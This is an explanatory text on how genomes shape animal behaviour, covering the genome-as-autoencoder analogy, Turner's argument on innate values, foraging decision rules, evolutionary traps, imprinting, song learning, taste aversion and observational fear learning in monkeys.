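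This result is nearly the opposite of what Shuvaev and colleagues found, probably because the two groups rewarded different things. Shuvaev and colleagues sought good performance before learning, while Midler and Pan Vazquez selected only for performance after it. A colt needs both, because it must survive its first day and learn its way around. Midler and Pan Vazquez's networks also inherited every weight, so their experiment does not test the effect of a small genome.

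### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose a more general picture of how a small genome relates to a whole animal. They reject the popular comparison with a blueprint because genes don't correspond to parts of the body in the way that parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. A recipe is closer, since it relies on the chemistry of baking without describing it, but they find this comparison too vague to build a theory on.

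Mitchell and Cheney prefer a comparison with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The middle layer has room for only a few numbers, called latent variables, so the network has to use them to represent what the pictures have in common. In a *variational* autoencoder, each latent variable is a range of likely values, and sampling from these ranges produces new pictures of horses rather than copies of old ones. Such a network contains a *generative model* of horse pictures. In their analogy, evolution does the encoding, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the growing embryo decodes them.

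This view helps explain why breeders can often change one trait without shifting the others, even though most traits depend on many gene variants and most variants affect several traits. In some networks that generate faces, adjusting a combination of latent variables can change a person's age but not their expression, even though no single variable represents age. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that combinations of gene variants can work in the same way. This view also fits the burrowing mice, since a variant could make their tunnels longer without containing any description of a tunnel.

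The analogy with an autoencoder is imperfect. An autoencoder learns by comparing its output with the original picture, whereas natural selection has no target animal for comparison and acts only on differences in how many offspring animals leave. An embryo also has to build its own decoder as it grows, because each new type of cell uses different parts of the genome. Mitchell and Cheney discuss both points and leave open how far the DNA letters themselves, rather than larger units, are the right latent variables. So far the model mostly organises facts biologists already knew. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict how an unfamiliar set of variants would change an animal.

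### Can genes point to an idea?

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that the genome cannot directly access some things, including the ideas of death and status, for a reason other than its size. Direct access to the idea of death, in his sense, would be an inherited circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and not otherwise.

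People learn the concept of death and probably store it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which Turner thinks starts out largely random. The cells that represent it should therefore vary from person to person. An inherited circuit for fearing death would need a connection to those cells, but growth rules guide nerve fibres by position and chemistry, which don't indicate what a cell will later represent. Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees but cannot write code before training that will find the trained system's concept of a tree. A larger genome would not help if learning still determined where concepts are stored.

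Turner infers that genes supply simpler things, such as the brain's layout, its ways of learning and some basic rewards, and that values and biases grow out of these. He first put the chance that the genome has access to several such concepts at 4 per cent, then raised it to 8, and later lowered it to 3, partly because of Lehrman's point that a chick's pecking develops from movements it makes in the egg. This seems a poor reason, because Lehrman's point concerns how a behaviour develops, not whether inherited circuits can connect to learned concepts.

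Turner accepts that genes can use signals from the senses, because the cells that carry them are in predictable places. The mouse's response to a looming shape is one example, and he allows that people might inherit a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Several replies to his essay build on this. If an inherited detector fires at some rough sign of a thing while the cortex is learning to represent the thing itself, their joint activity would strengthen the connections between them, wherever the concept is located. Imprinting seems to work roughly like this, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a similar model of reward circuits.

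Signals from inside the body could serve the same purpose. Circuits for hunger and fear are older than the cortex, and a person who learns what a weapon is will soon connect it with a racing heart. Turner later agreed that his essay should have discussed these older circuits, but he asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract ideas.

This reply explains love of family well. A baby could become attached to the faces and smells that are most often around it. These would usually be its relatives', and the same process would explain attachment to adoptive parents. The reply also predicts some mistakes that people do make, such as responding sexually to pictures and getting angry at objects. A circuit that recognised the concept itself should not make these mistakes.

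Nobody can learn to fear death by dying, but the fear may not need its own circuit. A defender of Turner's argument pointed out that anyone who wants things that require being alive has a reason to avoid dying once they understand what it means. The fact that nearly everyone fears death is therefore poor evidence that genes specify the fear.

Status and cheating are the hard cases. Turner challenged his critics to name a signal that reliably occurs when someone is being cheated, and thought the candidates he could come up with were implausible. Possible cues for status include posture, tone of voice and where other people are looking. Nobody in the exchange showed that cues like these are enough.

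There is also some evidence against Turner's premise that the location of concepts is unpredictable. He points out that people born blind still care about others, even though their cortex develops so differently that a circuit checking the usual location for thoughts about people would miss those thoughts. But Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught people who had been blind from an early age to recognise simple faces converted into sound. The sounds activated an area on the left side of the brain that responds to faces in sighted people. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found a similar preference for faces in the brains of people blind from birth.

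Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a brain area specifically for reading, yet the area that specialises in written words is in much the same place in different people. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of babies less than a week old, in which activity in this area already tracked activity in the language areas more closely than activity in neighbouring visual areas did. *The reading brain* suggests that these links exist because of older skills, such as matching lip movements to speech sounds. What the area responds to still depends on learning. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* cites evidence that in people who never learned to read, it responds no more to letters than to faces or objects.

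Inherited connections can therefore make the region that handles a category fairly predictable, but they do not determine which cells in that region will represent a particular word or face. Turner's circuit would need that finer detail. Faces and words also have typical shapes or sounds, so these studies do not show whether an idea like status has an equally predictable place. Perhaps inherited fibres reach roughly the right region, and signals from the senses or the body then select the cells. Genes would then influence learned concepts more than Turner allows, without storing an exact location for any of them.

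*The heritability of human values* objects that differences in values are partly genetic. Turner answers this kind of objection by noting that mathematical ability is heritable too, though selection is unlikely to have built in mathematics. A gene variant that made some brain region learn faster, for example, could produce a heritable difference in a skill it does not specify. Someone in the discussion of his essay proposed a sharper test, looking for a variant that changes how people think about seeking power and has no other visible effect. The difficult part would be showing that it had no other effect.

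## Decision rules that turn cues into actions

A genome can supply short rules that respond to an animal's current situation, but it can't list what the animal should do in every situation. Many of these decision rules combine a cue, a threshold and a response. Some bumblebees, for example, appear to leave a patch of flowers after finding two empty ones in a row, which Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) call the "two-strikes" rule in *Trust your gut*. The cue is an empty flower, the threshold is two in a row, and the response is to fly elsewhere.

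The rule works because two empty flowers usually mean that the flowers nearby are empty too. A cue can also come from inside the body, as hunger does. The response can change gradually instead of switching at a sharp threshold. For example, an animal might search a little harder for each bit of fat it loses.

*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a rule describes what an animal does without specifying how its nervous system does it. A bee can follow the two-strikes rule without being able to count. Its tendency to leave might rise with each empty flower and fall back after a full one.

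### Horned and hornless beetles

A bee chooses whether to leave many times a day, and a bad choice does it little harm. Other rules act once, during growth, and their effects are permanent. A larva of the dung beetle *Onthophagus taurus* feeds on a ball of dung that its mother provides. Male larvae with plenty to eat become large adults with a pair of long, curved horns, while those with less become small adults with almost none. The cue is nutrition, the threshold is a critical body size, and the response is to grow horns. Horn size is determined in the 48 hours before a male pupates, according to *Comparative metabolomic analysis of polyphenic horn development in the dung beetle* (2022). Adult beetles do not moult, so a male's horns cannot change later.

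The two kinds of male also mate in different ways. Horned males fight to defend the entrances of tunnels where females are breeding, as Moczek and Emlen (2000) describe in *Male horn dimorphism in the scarab beetle, Onthophagus taurus*. Small males avoid these fights and sneak in through unguarded or side tunnels. Emlen (1997) found in *Alternative reproductive tactics and male-dimorphism in the horned beetle Onthophagus acuminatus* that both body size and relative horn length affected which male won a tunnel in that related species. A small male would probably lose even with horns, and horns take resources from other parts of the body. In several *Onthophagus* species, small males put more resources into their testes than large males do, which helps when a female mates with more than one male.

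In breeding experiments with *O. taurus*, a father's horns did not predict his sons' horns. A son inherits the rule, and his food largely determines which body the rule produces. But the threshold can evolve. People introduced the species to Australia about 50 years ago and brought it to the eastern United States by accident. *Genetic and Phenotypic Divergence in a Dung Beetle* (2024) reports that beetles in the two places are similar in size but now differ in the size at which males grow horns. Selection may have moved the threshold, but chance differences between the founding beetles could also have contributed.

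The switch is less sharp in some species than the standard account suggests. *Continuous phenotypic modulation explains male horn allometry in three dung beetle species* (Laini, Roggero and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of wild males, with 25, 48 and 76.5 per cent classed as intermediate in the three species. The researchers argue that horn growth in these beetles rises steeply but continuously with body size. The percentages depend on where they set the boundaries for "intermediate". They used the two bends of an S-shaped curve, and any such curve has a middle section. They also did not study *O. taurus*, in which intermediate males are rare. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume a sharp threshold just because two extreme forms exist.

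A permanent response makes sense when the cue predicts conditions for the rest of the animal's life. Adult beetles do not grow, so a larva's size shortly before it pupates predicts well how it will fare in fights as an adult. Researchers have proposed decision rules in humans too, including one for recognising siblings and one that brings puberty forward in harsh surroundings.

### The best time to leave a patch

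An animal that feeds in patches usually finds less food the longer it stays in one. If it leaves too early, it wastes time travelling, and if it leaves too late, it wastes time searching a nearly empty patch. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov worked out that the best time to leave is when the animal's current rate of gain falls to the average rate it can achieve over the long run, including travel time. This result is called the *marginal value theorem*.

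Suppose that all patches are alike, that an animal gains g(t) units of food by staying in a patch for t minutes, and that it takes T minutes to reach the next one. It gains g(t) every t + T minutes, so its long-run rate is g(t)/(t + T). Setting the derivative of this rate to zero gives

g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T)

The left side is the animal's current rate of finding food, and the right side is its long-run average rate. Staying raises the average while the current rate is higher and lowers it once the current rate is lower.

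For a worked example, let g(t) = Gt/(t + a), where G is all the food in the patch and a is the time it takes to find half of it. Then g′(t) = Ga/(t + a)², and the theorem becomes

Ga/(t + a)² = Gt/[(t + a)(t + T)]

Cancelling G and one factor of (t + a), then multiplying out, gives at + aT = t² + at. The best stay is therefore t = √(aT).

If a is 4 minutes and the journey takes 1 minute, the animal should stay for 2 minutes and take a third of the food. If the journey takes 9 minutes, it should stay for 6 minutes and take 60 per cent. A longer journey makes it worth searching the current patch more thoroughly, but a journey nine times as long only triples the best length of stay.

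The answer also does not have to be exact. If the journey takes 9 minutes and the ideal stay is 6, an animal that stays for 4 or 9 minutes loses less than 4 per cent of its long-run rate. A rough rule can therefore do nearly as well as an exact calculation, so there is little selection pressure to improve it.

The theorem also predicts that an animal should stay longer in a rich patch than in a poor one, and should leave each when its rate of gain has fallen to the same level. Biologists have tested these predictions extensively on parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. The larvae eat the host, so each suitable host a female finds can increase her number of offspring.

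Wajnberg (2006) reviewed these experiments in *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*. In most of the species studied, females stayed longer in patches with more hosts. Experimenters imitated longer journeys between patches by holding wasps captive, and longer captivity led to longer stays in four of the five species tested. Only two studies checked whether wasps left patches of different quality at the same rate of gain, and one found that they did.

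The theorem thus predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, reaches the same conclusion about foraging animals in general, and adds that models fit better when they include hunger, predators and the other things an animal could be doing. The theorem leaves these out, and it also assumes that the animal knows the average rate of gain across its surroundings, which a wasp that has just arrived in an area could not know.

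### How a wasp decides when to leave

A wasp cannot calculate the best time to leave a patch of hosts, but it could follow a simple rule, such as leaving after a fixed time, after finding a fixed number of hosts, or after a fixed time without finding one. The best rule depends on how the hosts are spread out.

If some patches hold many hosts and others few, finding a host suggests that the patch is a good one, so the wasp should stay longer. A rule that restarts the clock at each host has this effect. If every patch holds the same number of hosts, finding one means only that one fewer is left, and the wasp should leave after finding a fixed number. If hosts are scattered at random, finding one doesn't indicate how many remain, and leaving after a fixed time works best.

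In *Behavioural Aspects of Foraging in the Parasitoid Nemeritis canescens (Gran.)* (1977), Jeffrey Waage studied a more flexible rule in a small wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars of the Indian meal moth. The caterpillars live hidden in their food and leave a secretion as they feed. Waage found that this secretion makes the wasp probe for hosts. When the wasp reaches the edge of the patch and the scent disappears, it turns back towards the centre. This response gradually weakens, and eventually the wasp leaves the patch.

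More hosts produce a stronger scent, which makes the wasp stay longer. Laying an egg also extends the visit, and eggs laid in quick succession have a different effect from the same number spread out. In 1979 Waage turned these findings into a model. The wasp arrives with a tendency to stay, which falls steadily with time and jumps up whenever it lays an egg. It leaves when the tendency reaches a threshold. Its total stay is

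t = (s + I₁ + I₂ + … − r)/b

where s is the starting tendency set by the scent, each I is the increase from one egg, r is the threshold, and b is the rate at which the tendency falls.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tendency starts at 10 and falls by 1 a minute, and that the wasp leaves when the tendency reaches 2. A wasp that lays no eggs leaves after 8 minutes. If each egg adds 3, a wasp that lays two eggs before the tendency reaches 2 stays for 14 minutes. The wasp stays longer in richer patches, as it should according to the theorem, without estimating an average or comparing anything with it.

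The rule could also produce longer stays after longer journeys. Waage found that wasps habituate to the scent and that this affects how long they stay in later patches. If the habituation wears off during a journey, a wasp that has travelled further should respond more strongly when it arrives. The wasp would then make the right adjustment without measuring travel time.

But later experiments on the same species, now called *Venturia canescens*, found that laying an egg made a wasp more likely to leave. Wajnberg lists more than a dozen species in which laying eggs or encountering hosts lengthens the visit, and about a dozen in which it shortens the visit. One wasp, *Cardiochiles nigriceps*, leaves as soon as it has laid a single egg. Another, *Aphidius rhopalosiphi*, tends to stay longer after each egg at first, but becomes more likely to leave as its supply of eggs runs down.

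These differences might reflect how each species' hosts are distributed. Laying an egg should lengthen a female's stay in a patch if hosts are clumped and shorten it if they are spread evenly. Computer models of a few well-studied species support this explanation, but for most species nobody knows enough about where the hosts live to test it. The experimental method can also change the result. The evidence that selection could have shaped these rules is better, because some populations contain genetic variation in them.

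### Body fat as a memory

Waage's wasp responds to scent and to the hosts it finds. Higginson and colleagues asked how well an animal could do with even less information, if it adjusted its behaviour only to its energy reserves.

In their model, a small bird has to survive 2,000 time steps, representing roughly 100 days of winter. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 100 units, and starves if it runs out. Each food item provides 5 or 6 units. When the bird forages as hard as it can, its chance of finding food in each step is 0.7 in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones. Good and bad periods each last 100 steps on average. Foraging harder brings in more food but exposes the bird to predators, and a fatter bird is less agile and so easier to catch.

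How hard the bird should forage depends on both its reserves and the food supply. If it has less than about 30 units in reserve, it should forage harder when food is scarce, because it is close to starving. If it has more, it should forage less when food is scarce and wait for conditions to improve.

The researchers compared several kinds of bird, each using the best strategy possible with its information. One always knew the current conditions. A second was a Bayesian learner, which kept an estimate of the probability that conditions were good and updated it after every success or failure. For example, suppose the learner thinks that good and bad conditions are equally likely, forages at full effort and finds nothing. This happens with probability 0.3 in good conditions and 0.7 in bad ones, so the probability of good conditions falls to

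(0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

The learner then allows for the chance that conditions have changed since.

A third bird kept no record of its successes and failures and responded only to its reserves. Its chance of surviving the winter was within 0.04 per cent of the Bayesian learner's at the standard settings, and within 1 per cent at most of the other settings tested. The learner had a clear advantage mainly when conditions changed greatly and fairly often.

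The simple strategy works because a bird's fat reserves build up when food is plentiful and shrink when it is scarce. A fat bird has probably been living in good conditions, and if conditions usually persist for a while, they are probably still good.

Eating more when close to starving makes sense even if a bird's reserves tell it nothing about current conditions, so the researchers tested whether information contributed to the strategy's success. They compared the reserve-based bird with one that responded to hunger but always acted as though the chance of good conditions was the same. The reserve-based bird did much better when good and bad periods were long and about equally common, which indicates that in such environments its response to reserves helped it match its behaviour to the conditions as well as avoid starvation.

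The result does not show that real birds use this strategy. Higginson and colleagues suggest testing this by changing hormones that signal hunger or fullness while controlling how much food an animal finds. If the animal's behaviour follows the hormones rather than how much food it finds, the animal is probably using something like the reserve-based rule.

The strategy is simple for the bird to use, but finding it required a computer to search for the best foraging effort at every level of reserves, given how often conditions change and how dangerous foraging is. In nature, the strategy would have to evolve by selection over many generations. A rule that is simple to use can therefore contain a good deal of information about the environment in which it evolved.

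### Rules fitted to a whole environment

Experiments usually give animals small, artificial problems, and a rule that works well over a lifetime can do badly at them. Fawcett and colleagues argue that this explains some behaviour that looks irrational. Selection favours rules that do well on average across the situations a species has met. In most natural environments, conditions vary but tend to persist, so food that is plentiful today will probably be plentiful tomorrow. Experimenters often remove this pattern, but the animal may still behave as though it were there.

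When birds, insects and fish choose between two sources of food, they tend to prefer the one they learned about while hungry, even if the other is just as good or better. Past hunger does not make food more nutritious now, but in nature a hungry animal is often living through a period of scarcity, when choosing well matters most. Computer simulations suggest that selection can favour this preference if rich and poor periods alternate slowly, each has a different best food, and the animal cannot tell directly which period it is in.

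An option that an animal does not choose can also affect what it should do. For example, a feeding site may have plenty of food but be dangerous. A well-fed animal should avoid it, but if the site will still be available later, the animal can go there in an emergency. It can therefore let its reserves run lower and choose safer sites in the meantime. If the dangerous site disappears, the animal may have to take more risks now. Adding or removing a rejected option can thus change the animal's choice between the others, which breaks a standard principle of rational choice. In a laboratory test, today's options may have no bearing on tomorrow's, and the same behaviour is then a mistake.

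A rule can be too optimistic about danger and still be the best one available. Suppose an animal has to survive 100 days before it can breed, and predators are either common throughout or rare throughout, but it cannot tell which. If predators are so common that even a careful animal has only a 95 per cent chance of surviving each day, its chance of surviving all 100 days is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so it will almost certainly die whatever it does. Caution makes more difference when predators are rare, so selection should favour a level of caution close to the best one for those conditions. That level would look reckless to an observer who averaged the danger over both cases.

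These arguments show that irrational-looking behaviour can come from a good rule, but a researcher can easily invent an environment where almost any mistake would have been useful. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that models should also predict where a bias will be strongest. They suggest that some biases might be stronger in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazing animals with a steady supply.

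Comparisons between species could test this. Honeybees used to a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that have only ever had the weaker one. Researchers have found similar disappointment effects in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The pattern may reflect different environments, but it could also reflect differences in the animals' inherited nervous systems. Fawcett and colleagues suggest testing the idea more directly by letting fruit flies or worms evolve under different patterns of environmental change and seeing whether different biases appear.

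### Beetles and beer bottles

A decision rule fails when its cue no longer occurs with whatever made that cue useful. In the early 1980s the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles by a road in Western Australia. Females of this species are large, brown and shiny, with a dimpled surface, and the bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps that caught the light. When Gwynne and Rentz put bottles out on open ground, males flew to them and stayed until someone removed them, and one would not leave even while ants were attacking it.

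For most of the species' history, a male that approached anything large, brown, shiny and bumpy would usually find a female. Also checking whether the object was a beetle would have brought males little benefit, because nothing else around them looked so much like one. The bottle may even have been more attractive than a female, since it had the same features on a much larger scale. Ethologists call such an exaggerated cue a *supernormal stimulus*.

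The beetles are a well-known example of an *evolutionary trap*, in which a sudden environmental change, usually caused by people, leads an animal to make a harmful choice by following a cue that used to be reliable, even though a better option is still available. The better option separates a trap from other kinds of mismatch, the harm or waste that follows when the environment loses a regularity that a mechanism evolved to exploit. The male beetles could have looked for females instead, whereas an animal that starves because a drought has destroyed all its food is not in a trap, because it had nothing better to choose.

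Newly hatched sea turtles come out of the sand at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on an undeveloped beach is usually over the sea. Where there are bright buildings behind the beach, many crawl inland and die of exhaustion or dehydration, or are eaten by predators. A hatchling has little chance to learn from this mistake, because the first journey is often the only one it makes.

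An animal that knows more about present conditions can still do worse when the environment changes at an unfamiliar rate. Higginson and colleagues also tested their birds in winters where conditions changed faster or slower than in the environment their strategies were designed for. The bird that always knew the current conditions often did worse than the learner and the reserve-based bird. It knew when food was scarce, for example, but misjudged how long the shortage would last. The other two did not know the current conditions directly, but the learner's estimates and the reserve-based bird's reserves changed with what happened to them. The learner coped better when conditions changed faster than expected, and the reserve-based bird coped better when they changed more slowly.

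Biologists have confirmed relatively few evolutionary traps, partly because the evidence is hard to collect. They have to show that animals choose the harmful option at least as readily as the better one, and that those that choose it survive or reproduce less well. Gwynne and Rentz's observations clearly show that the bottles attracted the beetles, but not how many fewer offspring the beetles had as a result. When people know which cue is misleading, they can sometimes remove it without waiting for the animals to evolve. Some coastal towns, for instance, shield or turn off lights near the beach while turtles are hatching.

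## Learning steered by inherited biases

A turtle hatchling inherits the cue that leads it to the sea, though the same cue can lead it to a lit car park. A gosling has to learn whom to follow, but it inherits a way of learning that usually leads it to its mother. In guided learning of this kind, selection shapes the learning mechanism and experience supplies the content. Selection can affect which inputs an animal learns from, which events it readily connects, and when in its life it learns.

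An animal's behaviour also affects the data it learns from. Halpern and Lotem (2021), in *The brain as a probabilistic transducer*, propose a model in which the brain at first treats whatever it encounters often as meaningful. Changing what the animal encounters therefore changes what it learns, so they argue that selection has to adjust the supply of data and the settings of the learning mechanism together. For example, a gosling that stays close to its mother sees her more than anything else, so a fairly simple learning rule can pick her out.

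### Imprinting

Newly hatched geese, ducks and chickens approach a conspicuous moving object and stay near it. As they do, they learn what it looks like, and they soon prefer it to anything else and avoid unfamiliar objects. Biologists call this *filial imprinting*, and it requires no food or other obvious reward. The bird's genes could not specify the appearance of the individual it should follow, since each brood has a different mother.

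The inherited tendency to follow is broad enough that chicks in a laboratory will imprint on boxes, balls and flashing lights. This rarely causes problems in nature, where chicks' preferences for hen-like objects and animal-like movement also help lead them to their mother.

Imprinting also depends on timing. In the 1950s A. O. Ramsay and Eckhard Hess let mallard ducklings follow a moving decoy at different ages, and later gave them a choice between it and another decoy. Ducklings that had followed the decoy 13 to 16 hours after hatching chose it most reliably. Biologists first called this window a *critical period*, but many now prefer *sensitive period* because its limits can shift. A chick that spends its first days in the dark, for example, stays ready to imprint for longer. Imprinting itself seems to help end the period, since a bird that has learned one object avoids others and gets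 little chance to learn them.

### Which songs a sparrow copies

Young sparrows learn their songs in two stages (Podos, Peters and Nowicki, 2004). They first memorise songs they hear during a sensitive period. Later they begin to sing, at first very variably, and refine their song through practice that can last more than a month. Males raised alone develop simpler songs than wild birds if they hear no song, but they sing normally if they hear recordings of their own species at the right age.

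A young sparrow in the wild hears the songs of many species and needs a way to choose which to copy. In the 1970s, the ethologists Peter Marler and Susan Peters studied this in swamp sparrows, which often live within earshot of song sparrows. A swamp sparrow repeats one syllable throughout its song, while a song sparrow sings several different parts. Marler and Peters cut syllables from both species' songs and arranged them in either species' pattern. Young swamp sparrows copied only swamp sparrow syllables, regardless of the pattern.

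Song sparrows learn song sparrow syllables, so the syllables that the swamp sparrows ignored can be learned, though they might be hard for a swamp sparrow to sing. Evidence from a related species suggests that the preference begins earlier, in how the birds listen. Whaling, Solis and colleagues (1997), in *Acoustic and neural bases for innate recognition of song*, played recordings to fledgling white-crowned sparrows that had no experience of song. The birds called more in response to their own species' song than to others. Single phrases and songs played backwards drew as strong a response as a whole song played normally, so the birds cannot have been comparing what they heard with a complete inherited recording. *A species-specific acoustic cue for selective song learning in the white-crowned sparrow* (2000) reports that the whistle that opens every white-crowned sparrow's song helps to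 guide which songs young birds learn.

Marler and others explained such results with an *auditory template*, an inherited but rough specification of what the song should sound like. The young bird uses it to choose a song to memorise, then practises until its voice matches the memory. This practice requires the bird to hear itself. When researchers deafened swamp and song sparrows at 17 to 23 days of age, before they had begun to sing, the birds produced badly formed notes and syllables as adults.

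The deafened song sparrows still sang songs with more parts than the deafened swamp sparrows did, and the two species' songs also tended to differ in length and pitch. These birds could not hear themselves to compare their singing with a template, so some of the difference between the species must develop without hearing, perhaps in the circuits that control singing. Song learning therefore involves both this development and a guided search for something to copy.

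The sensitive period is also less rigid than the first experiments suggested. White-crowned sparrows learn from recordings mainly between about 10 and 50 days of age. In the 1980s Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich housed older birds next to live singers, and many learned from them, in some cases from a finch of another species. Live singers evidently influence the birds in a way that recordings don't, so the age limit found with recordings may be due to the method as much as to the bird.

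### Taste with illness, light with shock

Until the 1960s, most psychologists who studied animal learning assumed that an animal could learn to connect any cue it noticed with any consequence, so they could study learning with whatever cues were convenient. John Garcia came across an exception while studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber but not in their home cages. The water in the chamber came from plastic bottles and the water at home from glass ones, and Garcia suspected that the rats had connected the taste of plastic with feeling ill. When he added saccharin to the water, the effect became much stronger.

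Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then compared two kinds of cue and two kinds of punishment. Thirsty rats licked at a spout of flavoured water, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click, so every lick delivered both the taste and the "bright-noisy" cue. Lithium chloride or X-rays then made some groups ill, while other groups received an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds of training, the experimenters tested each cue separately, offering either flavoured water without the light and noise or plain water with them.

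| Cue in the test | Rats made ill in training | Rats shocked in training |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Strong avoidance | Little avoidance |
| Light and noise | Little avoidance | Strong avoidance |

Only an explanation that involves the combination of cue and consequence fits all four results. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights and noises, the shocked rats should have avoided the taste too, but they mostly avoided the light and noise. If illness were just a more effective punishment than shock, it should have produced the stronger aversion to both cues, which it did not.

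Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalls that some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others thought it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues. Shocked rats learned to avoid pellets of a particular size, while sick rats learned to avoid a particular taste.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes a serious weakness in the original experiment. The experiment had no control groups, so it could not separate learning from *sensitization*, a temporary increase in an animal's reaction to certain stimuli. A rat that feels ill might become wary of any unusual taste, and a rat that has just been hurt might become wary of any light or noise, without having learned any association. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief.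 Shock had an effect only when it came immediately before the test, and illness made rats warier of saccharin after 35 minutes but not after six hours.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which sensitization could not produce the result. Each rat had a single training session, in which licking a spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. Some rats then received lithium, some a shock and some a harmless injection of salt water. The next day the experimenters shocked the rats that had been ill and gave lithium to those that had been shocked. Every trained rat had now experienced both punishments, so the groups differed only in which cue had come before which punishment. Four days later the rats almost completely avoided saccharin if illness had followed it, and the light if shock had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

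Adult rats could have learned from experience that food affects the stomach and that lights and noises go with outside events, and so which cues to connect with which consequences. Domjan and his colleagues tested this explanation with five-day-old rats. Because a rat's eyes and ears are still closed at that age, the researchers replaced light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard underfoot, and they put saccharin directly into the pups' mouths. Pups made ill developed an aversion to the taste but not to the cardboard, while those given shocks developed an aversion to the cardboard but not to the taste. The researchers then found much the same in one-day-old pups.

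This leaves only experience in the womb or in the first hours of life, which seems an unlikely source for such a specific bias. Adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, but the youngest pups, at one day old, learned only if the lithium followed the taste at once, and not after a delay of 30 minutes. The bias towards certain pairs therefore appears before the ability to connect events far apart in time.

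According to Domjan, there are about three thousand published reports on taste aversion, but fewer than a dozen make the full comparison of two cues and two punishments. Textbooks usually describe the 1966 paper and leave out the later ones that answered its critics. The later experiments seem to me much better evidence.

### Bats that keep eating what made them ill

The rat experiments show that the bias develops very early, but they provide little evidence about why it evolved. If it evolved because it protects animals from poison, it should be weak or missing in a species whose food is hardly ever poisonous. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003), in *An exception to the rule*, tested this by comparing common vampire bats, which eat only vertebrate blood, with three bat species that have more varied diets, one that eats insects and two that eat fruit.

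In the experiment Milius describes in *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch*, the insect-eater and the fruit-eaters received food flavoured with cinnamon. The vampires received cow's blood with citric acid, which earlier tests had shown they could detect. An injection then made all the bats vomit, either immediately after the meal or an hour later. When the researchers next offered the same flavour, the bats with varied diets barely touched it, whatever the delay had been, but the vampires showed no significant aversion.

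Terk and Green (1980), in *Taste aversion learning in the bat, Carollia perspicillata*, had already found that another fruit-eating bat learns such aversions. Their control groups received salt water or no injection. That bat and the two fruit-eaters in the later study belong to the same family as the vampires, so the vampires' ancestors probably had the ability and lost it. General slowness to learn is a poor explanation, because vampire bats have unusually large brains for their size and forage flexibly, according to *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior*.

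The comparison is still weaker evidence than the experiments with rats. The vampires tasted a different flavour from the other bats, and the species also differ in other ways. Akst reports in *Vampire Bats Lack Bitter Taste* that vampires have largely lost the ability to taste bitterness. Citric acid is sour, so this does not directly explain the result, but an animal can detect a flavour without finding it very noticeable. A vampire bat can also starve within a few days, so it might eat a suspect meal that an animal with larger energy reserves would refuse. The main weakness is that the comparison relies on a single species, which can differ from its relatives for many reasons. Tests of other animals with very narrow diets would help. Experiments with fruit flies provide more direct evidence that selection can produce learning biases, because researchers have bred such biases into the flies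 over a few dozen generations.

### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys caught in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but most of those raised in laboratories are not. The fear therefore does not develop reliably regardless of how a monkey is raised. But laboratory monkeys acquire it quickly if they watch another monkey react fearfully to a snake. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether these monkeys would learn to fear anything in the same way.

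A monkey that is frightened of snakes won't react as fearfully to a flower, so Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the tapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. The frightened behaviour was identical in both versions. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

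Before and after this training, each monkey could reach over an object in an open box to take a piece of food. The researchers timed how long each reach took and counted signs of distress such as grimacing and clutching the cage. At first the monkeys reached quickly over both toy snakes and flowers. Afterwards, those that had watched the snake version were much slower to reach over a toy snake and showed more distress, while those that had watched the flower version reached over flowers as readily as before.

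In a second experiment, Cook and Mineka split 20 other monkeys into two groups and showed both groups a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey react fearfully to the crocodile and calmly to the rabbit, and the other group saw the opposite. Only the first group learned a fear, and only of the crocodile. This answers the objection about sensitization. If watching a frightened monkey simply made observers nervous of crocodiles, the second group should have become nervous of them too, since it had seen the same toy and the same displays of fear.

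Earlier experience cannot explain the difference, because these monkeys had never encountered snakes, flowers, crocodiles or rabbits. Salience probably does not explain it either, since the flowers were brightly coloured, at least to human eyes, and the snakes were dull. In a companion experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when the videotaped flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did. Monkeys could evidently see the flowers and learn about them, but did not readily learn to fear them.

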